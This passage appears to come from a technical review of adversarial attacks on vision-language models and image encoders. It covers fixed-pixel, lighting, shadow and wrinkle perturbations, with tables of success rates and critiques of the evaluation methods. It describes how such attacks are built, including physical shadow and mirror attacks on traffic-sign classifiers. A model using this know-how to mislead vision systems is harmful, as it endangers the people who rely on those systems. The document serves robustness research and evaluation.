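| LLaVA-1.5 | 78.60 | 46.40 | 32.20 | 68.00 | 47.45 | 20.55 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 72.10 | 44.20 | 27.90 | 64.00 | 48.87 | 15.13 |
| OpenFlamingo | 70.20 | 11.60 | 58.60 | 45.00 | 14.29 | 30.71 |
| BLIP-2 (FlanT5XL ViT-L) | 75.10 | 21.90 | 53.20 | 63.00 | 18.75 | 44.25 |
| BLIP-2 (FlanT5XL) | 74.96 | 59.00 | 15.96 | 54.00 | 19.78 | 34.22 |
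| InstructBLIP (FlanT5XL) | 76.50 | 40.90 | 35.60 | 68.00 | 44.67 | 23.33 |

Every system got worse at both captioning and question answering. In the published examples, the systems name the wrong object or material when captioning attacked pictures, and give wrong answers about categories, colours and counts.

The two BLIP-2 systems offer a rough check on the role of the encoder, because both use the language model FlanT5-XL. One lost 53 points on captions and the other lost 16. Hu and colleagues list EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 as the encoder for both, but the name of the system that lost 53 points indicates a smaller ViT-L encoder. If the name is right, the smaller encoder about tripled the damage to captions. The gap between the two systems was much smaller for question answering.

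Part of each drop in the answer columns may come from harder questions rather than the attack, because the clean and attacked scores probably come from different sets of questions. The clean scores are all whole numbers, which a set of 100 or 300 questions could produce. But if GPT-4 marks each answer as simply right or wrong, a set of either size can't produce the attacked scores of 14.29% and 18.75%.

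### How reliable are the GPT grades?

To check the grading, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini independently score the same LLaVA-1.5 outputs. Each task had 30 outputs from clean pictures and 30 from attacked ones.

The two judges agreed on 93.3% of the answers. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

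Kappa was 0.815 here, which implies a chance agreement of about 64%. A kappa this high is usually considered good, but the 95% interval is wide, from 0.526 to 1, because there were so few answers.

Captions were harder to grade consistently. The judges scored them from 0 to 30, and the intraclass correlation was only 0.301. This measure reaches 1 only if both judges give every caption the same score. If one judge gives three captions 24, 18 and 12 points and the other gives them 21, 15 and 9, their ordinary correlation is 1, but the constant three-point gap lowers the intraclass correlation to 0.89.

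GPT-4 scored captions 3.3 points higher than the other judge on average. The average disagreement was 3.7 points, so much of it came from GPT-4 scoring higher. Subtracting attacked scores from clean ones would cancel a constant gap, which makes the drops in the table more reliable than the scores. But the ordinary correlation was only 0.580, so the judges also differed on which captions were better.

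Random disagreement between the judges largely averages out over 300 photographs, and drops of more than 50 points are almost certainly real. The 16-point drop on BLIP-2 is less certain because the judges differ by the equivalent of about 11 points on a 100-point scale. If a judge was stricter with captions of attacked images than with captions of clean ones, that could account for much of that drop.

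Both judges are OpenAI models and may make the same mistakes, and no human has graded the same outputs. Hu and colleagues therefore treat the caption differences as secondary evidence and do not rely on them alone to claim that the attack transfers across tasks.

### A stricter test on the same pictures

A fall in consistency shows that captions got worse, but not that the attacker controlled them. The revision therefore tests whether classification, captioning and question answering all err towards a predefined target on the same picture. OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 is the surrogate model, BLIP-2 with FlanT5-XL writes the captions, and a version of LLaVA-1.6 answers the questions.

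Hu and colleagues first removed photographs on which the attacker could succeed without doing anything. They kept a photograph only if the caption of the clean version did not mention the target and the system's answers about the clean version lacked at least one of the target answers. This left 214 of the 300 photographs.

| Goal | Fixed X | Pixels chosen for each image (Top-k) |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder picks the target label | 177 (82.71%) | 203 (94.86%) |
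| The caption mentions the target | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| At least one target answer appears | 9 (4.21%) | 8 (3.74%) |
| All eligible target answers appear | 3 (1.40%) | 3 (1.40%) |

Choosing the pixels separately for each image made the attack succeed on 26 more images on the surrogate, but on no more elsewhere. The fixed shape therefore doesn't explain why the target failed to appear in the text.

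Even the nine successes on question answering may be mostly due to chance. A disturbed system will sometimes give the target answer by accident, especially to a question with few plausible answers, such as one about colour. The test did not include a control with random colours on the same lines, which would have shown how often this happens.

The result for captions is firmer, since no successes in 214 attempts means the true success rate is very likely below 1.4% for this attack on this captioner. The rate may be higher for other captioners, because the test seems to have used the BLIP-2 version whose captions suffered least in the main results. Testing OpenFlamingo, which lost 59 points, would have been more revealing.

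### Why damage can transfer when the target does not

It is easier to make a caption wrong than to make it mention a chosen object, because there are many wrong captions and relatively few mention that object. Suppose an attacker wants the system to describe a dog as a cat. If the system writes "a brown cushion on a sofa", the caption is wrong and its score falls, but the targeted attack has failed.

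The label test is also much easier for an attack to pass than the caption test. The surrogate has to pick one of 80 names, so the target name only needs to score higher than the other 79. In the invented dog example, "cat" scored highest although the similarity to "dog" had fallen only slightly, so a captioning model might still have mentioned a dog.

XSPA also targets only the vector for the whole image, so it can move that vector towards "cat" without adding anything cat-like to the grid of vectors that systems such as LLaVA take as input.

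Transfer between encoders makes the attack harder, but the gap exists even without it. *Breaking the weakest link* attacks each system through its own encoder and changes every pixel by up to 0.05, or about 13/255. A small language model then judges whether the new description differs from the original (damage) or matches the description of a randomly chosen target picture (control).

| System | Damage | Control |
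|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8% | 41.2% |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7% | 9.2% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 2.0% |

Raising the limit to 0.20 increased the best targeted rate to only about 46%. The damage rates may be a little high, because the judge might also find differences between two descriptions of an unaltered picture, and there is no figure for how often it would.

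Text-writing systems can still be controlled. The dense attack by Wang and colleagues, which made LLaVA output exact sentences, succeeded in at least 78% of cases for every prompt on all four of their systems. It works through the whole system, and its loss directly measures the probability of the sentence the attacker wants, which an encoder-only loss cannot do.

Changing a small, fixed set of pixels can also fool a captioning model. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) attacks BLIP, a 2022 captioning model, with a universal perturbation confined to a few patches. Parekh found the patches that received the most attention across a batch of photographs, then fitted their colours using gradients from the whole captioner. Seven patches of 16 by 16 pixels cover 1,792 pixels, only slightly more than the X covers on an image of the same size. They made BLIP produce a chosen word, such as "balloon" or "pillow",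 on 94% of new photographs on average, while three patches did so on 52%.

*CaptionFool* is not exactly comparable with XSPA, because it builds on an attack that does not limit how far each pixel may change. Its patches are therefore probably much more visible than the X. The arrangement of the pixels also mattered, as a version with scattered pixels needed about 20% of the image for reasonably reliable results. However, the attacker had to use the same colours on every photograph, unlike XSPA's. Access to the captioner's gradients is therefore more likely to explain the difference in control than the number of pixels or their fixed position.

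### What dense attacks achieve on newer systems

Commercial models keep their weights secret, so an attacker has to rely on transfer or on queries. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, tested targeted transfer on several that were current in August 2026. (MLLM, for multimodal large language model, is another name for a VLM that writes text.)

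The attacker starts with a photograph and a target picture, and may change each colour value in the photograph by up to 16/255. An optimiser makes the photograph's vectors resemble the target's on five surrogates at once: three CLIP encoders, a small open VLM, and DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. The optimiser aligns the vector for the whole picture and the patch vectors, which it sorts into ten groups and matches with similar groups in the target. Randomly changing brightness and colour balance during the search makes the result depend less on the surrogates.

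The commercial model then describes both the altered photograph and the target picture. GPT-4o rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and the attack counts as successful if the rating is at least 0.5. The table compares the results on 1,000 pairs of pictures with those of MPCAttack, the best earlier method on average.

| Model | MPCAttack | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
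| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

A tester with only the older method would have thought the GPT-5.6 models far more robust than they are. The gap between methods was even wider on six slightly older commercial models, where one method succeeded in 0.1% of cases and the newest in 75.0%, with the same surrogates and the same limit. Similarly, XSPA's failure to place its target in a caption doesn't show that captioning systems are robust, because a better attack might succeed with the same pixels.

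The attack succeeded in 88.5% of cases on LLaVA-1.6, one of the open systems in the study. Systems from the same family gave XSPA's target answers on about 4% of pictures. The tasks differ, and so do the limits on how much each attack can change the picture. By the linear estimate, a limit of 16/255 on every pixel value allows an effect about 24 times as large as a limit of 0.25 on only the pixels in the X.

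Removing patch alignment lowered average success on the six commercial models from 85.5% to 69.2% in a smaller test of 100 pairs. This fits the idea that attacking only the summary vector, as XSPA does, leaves much of the language model's input unchanged.

*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) also reports targeted success rates of 69.20% on Claude 4.6 and 76.50% on Claude 4.7. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows GPT-5, Gemini and Claude all describing a panda as a dog after altered pictures were uploaded through their ordinary browser interfaces. These are selected examples, so they give no success rate, but they show that such changes can still fool a model after a normal upload. In Jia and colleagues' tests, JPEG compression only lowered average success from 85.5% to 80.3%.

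Counting a rating of 0.5 as success is lenient, since GPT-4o can give that rating to descriptions that share a subject but differ in much else. Average similarity on the five newest models was 0.54. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) also applies a threshold of 0.9, under which four older attacks scored 0.0% on six commercial models. Those attacks could not have done well at 0.5 either, since their similarity averaged 0.06 at most.

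### Large internal changes that hardly affect the answer

Researchers sometimes use changes inside a model as evidence that an attack has worked. Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) warn against this in *Mind the Spike*, which examined 25 open VLMs with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. In ten of them, a few of the numbers that represent an image token can jump to thousands of times the typical size as the token passes through the language model. The paper calls this a visual spike.

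Ngnawé and colleagues wrote a white-box attack that creates or removes spikes. It finds the token vector direction that triggers a spike, then adjusts the pixels to move tokens towards or away from it. Pixel changes of at most 1/255 were enough in nine of the ten models. On InternVL3.5-14B, one such change raised the largest value from about 200 times the typical size to almost 20,000 times, but the model still answered "cheese" to a question about the picture.

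Across all the attacks, answers to yes-or-no questions stayed the same in 93% to 100% of attempts, and accuracy on open questions changed by 0.6 to 4.9 percentage points. Spikes seem to matter little to most of the models in normal use. When Ngnawé and colleagues prevented the spikes from forming, 1,599 of 1,600 yes-or-no answers stayed the same in eight of the ten models, though the captions of the other two changed considerably.

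These results show that a large internal change can leave the output almost unchanged. Shifted image vectors and scattered heatmaps, like those Hu and colleagues report for XSPA, are therefore no substitute for checking what the system writes. The results don't show that these models can withstand changes of 1/255, because the attack wasn't designed to change their answers.

### The missing test

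None of the closest published tests fully answers this question. HardPatch, by Ai and colleagues, picks its regions separately for each image. *InfraQR* computes a structured patch on CLIP-style surrogates and tries it on captioning and question-answering systems, but only with infrared images. *CaptionFool* alters the same positions in every image, but needs full access to a model from 2022. The studies of newer commercial models described above let the attacker change every pixel.

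An experimenter could fill this gap by restricting Jia and colleagues' method to the X, raising the cap to 0.25 and comparing the results with random colours on the same lines. Since the X allows only about one twenty-fourth of the estimated effect, targeted success would probably fall well below the rates in the table above. Untargeted damage is harder to predict because it needs much less control and nobody has measured how well current commercial models tolerate two strongly coloured lines.

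## How do shadow and lighting attacks work, and how far do they get?

A shadow or a lamp can change thousands of pixels at once, but the attacker chooses only a few numbers, such as its position and size. In digital tests, attacks of this kind lowered the accuracy of the four CLIP-style encoders used in the XSPA tests by up to 82 points. There is much less evidence for attacks with real light. They have consistently fooled small traffic-sign classifiers, but the tests on VLMs consist of short phone videos, with no overall success rate.

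### A triangular shadow on a traffic sign

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows can be Dangerous*, attacked two small convolutional networks that classify traffic signs, one for US signs from the LISA dataset and one for German signs from the GTSRB dataset. The attacker chooses the six coordinates that define a triangle's corners and darkens the part of the sign inside it.

To simulate the shadow, the attack converts the image to LAB, a colour space that stores lightness separately from two colour values. It then multiplies the lightness inside the triangle by 0.43, the average ratio measured in photographs of real shadows. A pixel with a lightness of 80 drops to about 34, while its colour values stay the same.

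The attacker only needs to be able to query the classifier and see its confidence scores. Particle swarm optimisation moves a group of candidate triangles around the sign. Each candidate moves partly towards the best position it has found and partly towards the best position found by any candidate. The search stops as soon as the classifier gives a wrong label, and can restart up to four times if it fails.

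This attack succeeded on 98.23% of the LISA images and 90.47% of the GTSRB images, and the successful attacks took an average of 91 and 127 queries, respectively. The rates include signs that the networks misclassified without a shadow, but those were at most 1% of the images. The rates fell to 73% and 67% with a weaker shadow that left the shaded area with 70% of its lightness. Using a nine-sided shape instead of a triangle raised success on GTSRB by only seven points.

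For the physical tests, Zhong and colleagues optimised each triangle over several copies of the image with random changes in perspective, blur, brightness and shadow strength. They then used a piece of cardboard to cast the shadow on a US 25 mph sign in sunlight, and filmed the sign as they approached it. The network misread all 220 frames, 96% of them as "35". In a dark stairwell lit by a flashlight, it misread 95% to 100% of the frames for each of four speed-limit signs. However, the researchers marked the sign by hand in every outdoor frame, so the outdoor test did not include finding the sign in the scene.

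The attack can keep working for a time as the sun moves, even if the cardboard stays in place. In a simulation with eight German signs, shadows planned for 8:30 in the morning fooled the classifier for anywhere from dozens of seconds to several minutes. The attack needs one strong light source, and it cannot target a particular wrong label.

Adding random shadows to the training images made the networks harder to fool, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. The attack's success rate fell to 59% on LISA and 74% on GTSRB, and the attacker needed several times as many queries. The networks were trained only on random shadows, so optimised ones still worked on most signs.

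### Sunlight from a mirror

In *Natural Light Can Also be Dangerous*, Hsiao, Huang and colleagues (2024) brighten a circle on the sign instead of darkening a triangle. Three numbers define the circle, two for its centre and one for its radius.

Light is harder to simulate than shadow because it can wash out saturated colours and reflect off black paint. Hsiao and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to predict how a patch of light changes a given sign. The network takes the clean image and a mask marking the circle to be lit, and outputs the change to add to the image. To make the digital training examples, they manually adjusted the colours of four signs per class.

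The search, called zeroth-order optimisation, estimates gradients from queries. The attacker moves the circle slightly in each direction, checks how the classifier's confidence scores change, then steps in the direction that raises the loss most. If the loss hardly changes in any direction, the search restarts somewhere else.

With 120 queries, the attack succeeded on 61% to 82% of daytime images and 87% to 99% of night-time images, depending on the dataset and classifier. For the physical test, the researchers reflected sunlight onto four real signs on their campus with a round mirror, and lit the same signs at night with a flashlight. The classifier misclassified all four signs under both conditions. The researchers had first adjusted the light simulator to each sign using a 20-second video, so an attacker needs some time at the scene. They show example photographs of the results but don't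 give a success rate over many frames.

Training on attacked images reduced the attack success rate in daytime to between 12% and 21%, whereas JPEG compression changed it by no more than six percentage points. The choice of network also matters. Khan, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared shadows, patches of light and simulated obstructions in *Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations*. Networks with spatial transformers, components that learn to realign the input image, resisted best, particularly against changes in lighting.

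A complete driving system may also be harder to fool than a classifier that labels one frame at a time. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found that commercial systems commonly remember signs they have already recognised, a design called spatial memorisation. When the researchers included this in their measure of attack success, some of their findings contradicted claims in earlier studies of physical attacks.

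### How ITA relights a photograph

Liu and colleagues call their virtual-lamp attack the Illumination Transformation Attack (ITA). If lamp i has position (x_i, y_i), intensity I_i and radius r_i, its light at a point z is

F_i(z) = I_i exp(−‖z − (x_i, y_i)‖² / (2 r_i²))

and the total light is the sum over the three lamps. This is a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, curve. At a distance of one radius from the centre, a lamp gives 61% of its full intensity, and at three radii it gives about 1%. Intensities range from 0.5 to 1 and radii from 10 to 50 pixels.

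A diffusion model called IC-Light then relights the photograph. Diffusion models generate an image by starting from noise and removing it step by step. IC-Light compresses the photograph and the lighting information into a smaller set of numbers, uses them to guide the generation of a new image, and expands the result to full size. The output should show the same scene under the new light, but IC-Light redraws every pixel, including those in areas the lamps barely reach.

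The attacker wants to maximise

L_adv − 0.1 L_perc − 0.01 L_dis

Here L_adv is −log p_y, where p_y is the encoder's probability for the true label, so it rises as that probability falls. L_perc is LPIPS, the measure of visual difference from the Top-k comparison, and discourages large changes to the picture. L_dis discourages the lamps from gathering in one place. For each pair of lamps less than 50 apart, it adds 50 minus their distance. Two lamps with the same intensity and radius that are 30 pixels apart add 20 to L_dis, which lowers the attack's objective by 0.2. The published formula has plus signs in front of the last two terms, but this would reward distortion and crowded lamps, so Liu and colleagues presumably intended minus signs.

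The search uses an evolution strategy called CMA-ES, which needs the encoder's scores but no gradients. It keeps a probability distribution over the twelve lamp numbers and repeats three steps:

1. Draw 20 lamp settings from the distribution and have IC-Light produce a picture for each.
2. Score each picture with the formula above.
3. Shift the distribution towards the settings that scored best, and adjust its spread and shape.

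With 200 rounds, one photograph can require up to 4,000 redrawn pictures, although the search can stop early.

Adding lamps does not always help. The main experiments used three lamps, but in a separate comparison two gave the highest success rate. The third lamp adds four numbers to the search, and the attacker cannot turn it off because the minimum intensity is 0.5.

### What ITA achieved

Liu and colleagues tested ITA on their 300 COCO photographs. They also adapted the two traffic-sign attacks to the same encoders, and the XSPA paper later used both as baselines. The table shows accuracy in per cent. "Random relighting" means that IC-Light redraws the photograph with unoptimised lamp settings.

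| Encoder | Clean | Natural light | Shadow | Random relighting | Optimised ITA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97 | 94 | 84 | 71 | 46 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93 | 93 | 79 | 67 | 51 |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98 | 97 | 82 | 81 | 64 |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98 | 97 | 95 | 84 + 9 = 93 | 84 |

The sum in EVA-CLIP's row separates the 84% accuracy that survived optimisation from the nine points that optimisation removed.

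Optimised lighting lowered accuracy by 51, 42, 34 and 14 points, in the order of the table. Random relighting alone lowered it by 26, 26, 17 and 5 points. On three of the four encoders, at least half of the drop therefore occurred without any search for harmful lamp positions.

The traffic-sign attacks did much less damage here than in their original tests. One possible reason is that traffic-sign classifiers take close crops of flat signs as input, whereas COCO photographs show whole scenes. CLIP-style encoders have also trained on far more varied pictures than small sign classifiers.

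To test captioning and question answering, Liu and colleagues reused images they had generated using CLIP-style encoders. They apparently tested each system on images from an encoder of the same type as its own. GPT-4 graded the outputs. The table shows how many points each system lost, calculated from the published scores.

| System | Captions, random | Captions, optimised | Answers, random | Answers, optimised |
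|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 9.6 | 14.9 | 9 | 20 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 2.9 | 10.5 | 14 | 21 |
| OpenFlamingo | 3.8 | 16.3 | 5 | 26 |
| BLIP-2 (FlanT5XL ViT-L) | 7.7 | 14.2 | 15 | 25 |
| BLIP-2 (FlanT5XL) | 5.5 | 13.0 | 3 | 21 |
| InstructBLIP (FlanT5XL) | 7.5 | 13.3 | 11 | 24 |

Optimised lighting made every system worse at captioning and question answering, and always lowered performance more than random relighting did. The drops in caption scores are close to the average disagreement between the two GPT judges in the XSPA study, so the drops in question answering are stronger evidence. The differences between systems are too small and irregular to show whether larger systems are more robust.

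### Does the light or the redrawing do the damage?

A diffusion model can change more than the light. It may smooth a texture, alter a small object or slightly redraw a face, and any of these could affect the label. Liu and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They note that the model's randomness can cause overexposure and underexposure, and they included the LPIPS term partly to limit reconstruction errors.

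The naturalness scores also suggest that redrawing has a considerable effect. GPT-4o's average score was 3.65 for the clean photographs, between 2.24 and 2.56 after random relighting, and between 2.11 and 2.17 after optimised ITA. At least 70% of the loss in naturalness therefore occurred with random relighting. However, these scores don't separate strange lighting from strange redrawing. They are also not very precise, because the four scores for random relighting differ by up to 0.32 when they should be almost equal, since random relighting doesn't depend on the encoder.

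Liu and colleagues compare ITA with untouched photographs and random relighting, but neither comparison isolates the effect of redrawing the image. It would help to pass each photograph through IC-Light with lighting as close as possible to the original, and then measure accuracy again. If OpenCLIP's accuracy fell from 97% to 80% in this test, about 17 points of ITA's 51-point drop would come from redrawing, 9 from random changes in light and 25 from the search. If accuracy stayed at 97%, redrawing without a change in lighting would be harmless.

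Even this control would be imperfect, because IC-Light might make more mistakes under dramatic lighting than under neutral lighting. A second control could apply only the lighting change to the original photograph, by calculating how much brighter or darker each area became and smoothing the result to remove redrawn detail. If the encoder still gave the wrong label, redrawn textures could not be the cause.

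If IC-Light starts from different noise each time, some of the search's 4,000 pictures may fool the encoder because of random changes in the redrawing rather than the lamps. The published algorithm draws a new picture from the final lamp distribution, which should remove many of these accidental successes. Repeating the final settings with several noise seeds would show how many remain.

### LightD: from a few settings to a whole lighting image

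Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also use IC-Light in *Light as Deception*. They report that its two standard modes, which take either a text description of the lighting or a background picture, change the content of pictures, especially in the background. Their attack, LightD, instead supplies an image containing only a colour gradient. They say this changes the lighting without changing the content, but they support the claim with examples and do not measure it with a neutral control.

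LightD starts with settings for two colours, the balance between them and the direction of the light. GPT-4o suggests the colours and direction based on the photograph. Yang and colleagues prompt it for a combination that obscures details, and they mention black as an option, although they present this step as a way to keep the lighting natural.

The attacker then needs white-box access to the target system, because LightD uses gradients to adjust first the colours and their balance, and then the pixels of the lighting image. The second step gives the attacker far more freedom than ITA's twelve numbers do. It also requires gradients through IC-Light, which Liu and colleagues avoided needing by using an evolution strategy.

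The first test used 1,000 COCO photographs and three captioning systems. CIDEr scores fell by 81% on CLIPCap, 63% on BLIP and 39% on BLIP-2. On questions about COCO photographs, BLIP's accuracy fell from 86.54% to 58.26% and BLIP-2's from 56.75% to 40.31%.

A comparison on BLIP-2 shows which step matters most.

| What the attacker optimises | CIDEr |
|---|---|
| Nothing (clean image) | 1.330 |
| Colours and their balance | 1.136 |
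| The lighting image | 0.868 |
| Both | 0.811 |

Adjusting only the few lighting settings achieved a little over a third of the full attack's effect, so LightD's headline results are poor evidence of what an attacker limited to such settings can do. GPT-4o's advice made little difference, since random starting colours gave a CIDEr score of 0.829.

Yang and colleagues measured naturalness with NIQE, an automatic image-quality score computed without reference to the original image. On COCO captioning, the attacked pictures scored better than the clean ones for two systems and much worse for the third. The scores are therefore weak evidence of whether a person would find the lighting suspicious. They ran all the tests digitally.

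### A coloured triangle from a flashlight

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, designed an attack that someone can carry out with a flashlight, a coloured plastic sheet and a paper cut-out. The attacker projects a triangle of coloured light whose corners lie on a circle. Nine numbers describe the triangle: two set the circle's centre, one its radius, three the angles of the corners on the circle, and three the colour.

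The triangle fits inside a circle whose radius is at most a fifth of the image's shorter side, so it covers at most about 5% of a square image. In the digital version, the triangle is half transparent.

A genetic algorithm searches for the nine numbers. It starts with 50 random triangles and keeps the ones that best lower the probability of the true label and spread the remaining probability over many wrong labels. It then combines their settings and adds small random changes to produce the next generation, for up to 200 generations. The attacker needs the encoder's label probabilities but not its gradients.

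Zhao and colleagues used the same 300 photographs as Liu and colleagues.

| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with the digital triangle | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 29% | 68 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 11% | 82 |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 23% | 75 |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 36% | 62 |

These drops are much larger than ITA's, and no diffusion model redrew the pictures. Attackers can therefore cause large drops with a light-like pattern alone, but this does not show how much of ITA's effect came from redrawing.

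The scoring formula affected how well the search worked. OpenCLIP's accuracy was 44% when the attacker scored triangles only by the true label's probability, 31% when it used the logarithm of that probability, and 29% when the score also rewarded uncertainty. As with XSPA's penalties, the weaker searches missed many changes that would have fooled the model.

The pictures also transferred to the six captioning and question-answering systems. Caption scores fell by 16 to 28 points and answer scores by 38 to 57. OpenFlamingo's share of correct answers fell from 45% to 3%.

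However, some of the successful digital triangles may be impossible to reproduce with real light. If the program blends colours in the usual way, a half-transparent blue triangle halves the red and green values of a white wall. A blue flashlight can only add light to the wall, although the camera may then darken the whole picture to compensate. The digital attacker can also choose black, which no lamp can project.

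For the physical test, Zhao and colleagues measured the plastic sheet's colour as it appeared on camera and started the search from that colour. They optimised a triangle on a clean video frame, cut out the shape, and projected it onto the scene while a phone on a tripod recorded for five to seven seconds. They calculated the share of frames that each encoder misclassified.

The projected light fooled the encoders, but the published success rates are for individual examples, with no average over a stated set of objects. The encoders also ranked differently than in the digital test. EVA-CLIP, which had kept the highest accuracy against digital triangles, had one of the higher attack success rates under projected light. OpenAI's encoder had been the easiest to fool digitally but was among the harder ones to fool with real light. Digital results may therefore be a poor guide to which encoder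 is safest under real light.

The evidence on how real light affects captions and answers consists of selected frames. In one, a system described a bowl on a shelf as "a coffee table with a built-in sink". In others, systems mistook a backpack for a vase and a computer mouse for a remote control. These examples show that such errors can happen, but not how often.

A stronger test would use a fixed list of objects and several camera positions, and report the results for every frame. It would also include the same triangle of light in a random place, because any bright coloured patch might cause some errors. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much the search improves the physical attack.

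Zhao and colleagues call their method the first physical attack on VLMs. Westerhoff and colleagues had already fooled these models with handwritten notes in real scenes, so the claim is more plausible if it refers only to attacks that use light.

### Wrinkles

Attackers can also bend a picture without choosing individual pixels. In *When Surfaces Lie*, Hu and colleagues simulate the folds of fabric or paper by adding together large, medium and small waves. The result is a height z for every point of the image. The program then moves the image content according to the slope of the surface:

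new horizontal position = u + γ_u ∂z/∂u

The vertical formula has the same form. Here u is the original position and γ_u sets the strength of the distortion. Flat areas stay in place, while steep folds stretch or squeeze the picture. The program also brightens or darkens the surface slightly to match the folds.

A genetic algorithm chooses settings such as the height, frequency and number of the waves, using only the encoder's scores. Once a candidate fools the encoder, the algorithm favours versions that look more like the original. The centres of the waves are random, so the search works partly by keeping arrangements that happen to score well.

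Hu and colleagues report that the wrinkles damage captions and answers more than ITA and the two traffic-sign attacks do. The wrinkle attack can change any number of pixels, and a slight bend can alter almost every colour value in a detailed photograph while leaving its objects easy to recognise.

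## Why can the fixed-pixel and lighting results not be ranked against each other?

Hu and colleagues compare XSPA with ITA and the two traffic-sign attacks, all of which change the light in a picture. XSPA lowered the accuracy of all four encoders more than any of these attacks did, beating ITA by about three points on one encoder and by more than 20 on another. Hu and colleagues print XSPA's results in bold as the best in their table, but they caution that the comparison is not a "strict like-for-like ranking" because the lighting attacks do not share XSPA's fixed, sparse shape.

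The caution against ranking these results is justified for more reasons than the one stated. The fixed-pixel and lighting attackers also differ in their access to the model and in how much computation they use, and the figures for the lighting attacks almost certainly come from an earlier paper.

### When one set of changes contains another

*RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark for image classifiers, defines a threat model by the set of changes that the attacker may make. Two such sets have a clear order if one contains the other. If every change in A is also in B, then

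R(B) ≤ R(A)

where R is robust accuracy. A photograph counts towards R(B) only if no change in B misleads the model. All the changes in A are also in B, so the photograph counts towards R(A) too.

For example, changing the pixels in the X by up to 0.25 is a special case of changing any 1,532 pixels by up to 0.25. A model's robust accuracy against the X therefore can't be lower than its robust accuracy against an attacker who can choose which 1,532 pixels to change. Both attacks are special cases of one that can change every pixel by up to 0.25.

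Neither XSPA's set of allowed changes nor the set allowed by a dense limit of 8/255 contains the other. XSPA can change a pixel by 0.25, or about 64/255, which is eight times the dense limit, while a dense attack can change pixels off the X's lines. The containment rule therefore does not rank the two attacks, and a model could be more robust to either one.

The same is true of the X and ITA's lamps. Three soft lamps can't produce two thin coloured lines on an otherwise untouched picture, and changing the lines' colours can't change the lighting in the rest of the picture. Which attack is stronger can depend on the model, as two hypothetical models show. One fills in the pixels on the diagonals with nearby colours before it classifies a picture, so the X has no effect on it and would be weaker than the lamps, which still do. The other first evens out gradual differences in brightness, which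 might cancel most of the lamps' effect but would leave the lines, so the X would probably be the stronger attack.

Even when one set of allowed changes contains the other, the rule ranks only robust accuracies, not the results of particular attacks. A poor search of a large set can find fewer misleading changes than a good search of a small one. This happened on ALIGN, where changing squares of pixels fooled the model more often than changing freely placed pixels.

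### Which attacker has less freedom?

| | XSPA | ITA |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed | 1,532 (about 1%), in preset positions | Most of the image, potentially all of it |
| Limit on the change to each colour value | 0.25 | None |
| Numbers the attacker sets | 4,596 | 12 |
| Access to the encoder | Gradients | Scores only |
| Search | 200 gradient steps | Up to 4,000 scored renderings |
| Computing time per image | About 25 seconds | About 40 minutes |
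| Physical feasibility | Attacker must edit the image file | Possible in principle with real lamps, but tested only digitally |

The XSPA time is an estimate based on 100 steps taking 12 seconds, and Liu and colleagues reported the ITA time. Both teams used RTX 4090 graphics cards.

Hu and colleagues describe XSPA's budget as much stricter than that of dense attacks and flexible patches. It is stricter in the number of pixels changed, but XSPA's attacker sets 383 times as many numbers as ITA's. In an ordinary image file, each colour value on the X can move by up to 64 steps in either direction, which allows up to about 10^9,700 colourings. If each of ITA's twelve numbers had 1,000 distinguishable settings, there would be 10^36 lighting arrangements. ITA's attacker therefore has far fewer pictures to choose from, but each can differ from the original almost everywhere.

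Access to the encoder also favours XSPA. Both attacks run for 200 iterations, but each XSPA iteration is one gradient step, while each ITA iteration renders and scores 20 pictures. A single gradient covers all 4,596 of XSPA's values. An attacker with only scores could estimate that gradient by changing one value at a time, but this would take 4,597 queries per step and more than 900,000 over 200 steps. The same method would need only 13 renderings per step for ITA's twelve numbers. Other ways to estimate gradients need fewer queries but are less precise.

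The attacks need different access because of how they search, not because of what they change in the image. Yang and colleagues use gradients to adjust the lighting in LightD, and an attacker without gradients could still search for colours on the X, though probably much less efficiently. Each published result combines one kind of change with one search method, so comparing them doesn't show how much of XSPA's lead comes from the lines and how much from the gradients.

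Whether an attack needs to be physically feasible depends on what the attacker can access. XSPA is useless to someone who can light a shop window but can't alter the camera's files, while an attacker who uploads edited photographs doesn't need lamps.

### Converting the X's distortion into other units

A common measure of distortion might seem to offer a way around these differences. Hu and colleagues report an average PSNR of 34.17 decibels for XSPA. For colour values between 0 and 1, the definition is

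PSNR = −20 log₁₀(RMS change)

where the RMS (root-mean-square) change is the square root of the average squared change. Solving for it gives 10^(−34.17/20), or about 0.0196. Shifting every colour value in the picture by 0.0196, or 5/255, would produce the same PSNR. Multiplying by the square root of the 442,368 values gives an L2 distance of about 13.

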